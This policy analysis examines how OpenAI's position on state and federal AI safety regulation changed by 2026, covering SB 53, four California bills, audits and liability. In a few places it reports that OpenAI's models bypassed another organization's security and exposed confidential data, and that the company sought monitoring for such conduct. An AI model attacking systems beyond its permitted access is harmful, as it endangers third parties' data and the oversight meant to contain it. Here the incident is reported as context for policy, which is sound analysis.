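On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

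The request was narrow and closely tied to what had just happened, and it came only ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to turn it into a bill. But it was a striking change of principle. Legislators had left out of SB 53 the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed before training, and OpenAI was now asking a state to regulate how it trained and tested models. The danger, an AI model that can attack computer systems on its own, is as much a national-security matter as the CBRN risks that Jason Kwon had wanted in 2024 to reserve for federal agencies.

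The sponsors of the three state laws, Scott Wiener, Bores and Didech, thought the breach called for more than amendments. They asked the leading companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outside organizations verifying that each company kept to it. In their letter, which the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they called the models' behavior "a warning shot to us all." They did not want the agreement to replace legislation.

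### The four California bills

On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills, all of which Newsom signed.

| Bill | What it does | Who has to comply | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for independent organizations that assess AI systems | Organizations that seek the designation | September 9 |
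| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence | Auditors, who must register from 2029 | September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Limits minors' time on companion chatbots and requires safety plans and alerts to parents | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening of customers and orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of the equipment | September 30 |

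These endorsements are weaker evidence that OpenAI has changed its position than their number suggests. The legislature had already passed the bills, and Newsom signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support. Only SB 1119 places substantial new duties on OpenAI, and it concerns children's safety rather than catastrophic risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to submit a model for assessment.

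OpenAI had more to lose by supporting SB 1119. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies could face legal liability if they fail to act when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill on August 28, before he had decided whether to sign it.

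The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported its complaint that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI had made almost the same argument against SB 1047. Lehane now wrote that OpenAI would prefer federal assessments, but that without them California could help set the rules for a national system. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities."

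When Newsom signed the two auditing bills, he also called for "robust, national regulations that match the urgency of this moment," according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but he did not suggest that California should wait for federal rules.

### What survives of the 2024 position

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on July 15, Lehane made a narrower version of Kwon's national-security argument. He warned against "mission creep" and wrote that states should not manage significant national-security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the classified access and resources for that work. But he praised California, New York and Illinois for requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, all of which concern catastrophic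 risk. Lehane was arguing for dividing the work between the states and the federal government, whereas Kwon had cited federal expertise as a reason for states to stay out of the subject altogether.

That division makes sense for nuclear weapons but is harder to apply elsewhere. AB 1864, which OpenAI endorsed two months later, is a state law meant to keep people from obtaining the genetic material for a biological weapon, and preventing biological attacks is surely a national-security matter. Lehane might reconcile the two positions by arguing that the bill, as he describes it, makes companies follow federal screening standards. But a state could also have enforced rules written by federal experts in 2024, when SB 1047 would have required developers to consider federal guidance.

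In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI used the patchwork argument to say that states should not regulate frontier models, but in July 2026 Lehane used it to say that they should pass the same law. He named three core elements and said that without discipline there would be "policy creep" and a patchwork that diverted resources, especially at startups. The point about startups is still weak, but the general argument is better than the old one because matching laws keep most of the protection and avoid most of the duplicated work.

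It also leaves open how strict the matching laws should be. If every state must copy the first three, legislators cannot respond to new dangers. By September, Lehane was writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place," which is more consistent with OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53.

OpenAI still wants a federal framework, but the biggest change in its position is what that framework would require of developers. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership for companies. It now wants Congress to require testing, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports. This is closer to what Sam Altman requested in 2023, although Lehane did not ask for licenses.

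The China argument has faded. In 2025 Lehane warned that state rules could cause the country to lose its advantage. He does not name China in either of his 2026 posts, though he says in both that America should lead. In September 2026 he wrote that safeguards were "not a concession against innovation" and that OpenAI would support international standards even if they slowed the progress of its models.

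### Why OpenAI changed

Lehane attributes the September endorsements to more capable models, and the July breach surely contributed to the August request, which described almost exactly what OpenAI's models had done. But OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 by May, so neither the breach nor the models that followed it can explain that decision. Earlier warnings included Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and Politico linked growing concern about catastrophic risks to new models that could assist destructive cyberattacks.

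The deadlock in Congress fits the timing better. By May 2026, neither the 2025 moratorium nor President Trump's March request to Congress had led to a federal law. Politico describes reverse federalism as a backup strategy, and Lehane more or less says the same. But the deadlock explains only why OpenAI went to the states, not why it accepted audits in Illinois when it could have lobbied for a copy of SB 53. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI may have decided that supporting a stricter bill was the best way to influence the result.

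Commercial advantage over smaller rivals is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's support of the laws already in force, because those laws exempt small companies from nearly all their duties. It is a more plausible explanation for the rules OpenAI wants next. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and a company that has already taken such measures has good reason to want its competitors to take them too. Lehane wrote that federal rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which would spare startups but not a large company trying to catch up. Such a rule could still be good policy, because if OpenAI has slowed down to secure its models and a rival has not, the public is better off when both have to.

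The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that every rule OpenAI requested is something a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does. This claim is largely right and explains the content of OpenAI's proposals better than the other theories do. But the article goes too far in listing compulsory alignment tests before deployment among the rules OpenAI wants from Congress, because Lehane described those tests as OpenAI's own practice. Annual audits are a partial exception to the claim, since a company that already publishes a framework would still have to let outsiders check its compliance.

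Lehane also gave a political reason, telling Politico that relatively strong rules could help halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI. That gives OpenAI an interest in laws that reassure voters, whether or not those laws change much about how the company works, but less reason to welcome a severe law. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state.

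Liability is the clearest limit on OpenAI's change of position. It asked for protection from liability in March 2025 and supported SB 3444 in April 2026. In July, Lehane wrote that federal testing could prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward." None of the three frontier laws he praises makes a developer newly liable to the victims of a catastrophe. OpenAI has accepted more disclosure and outside checking than it did in 2024, but it has not endorsed a state law that would make it pay for a catastrophe caused by its carelessness.
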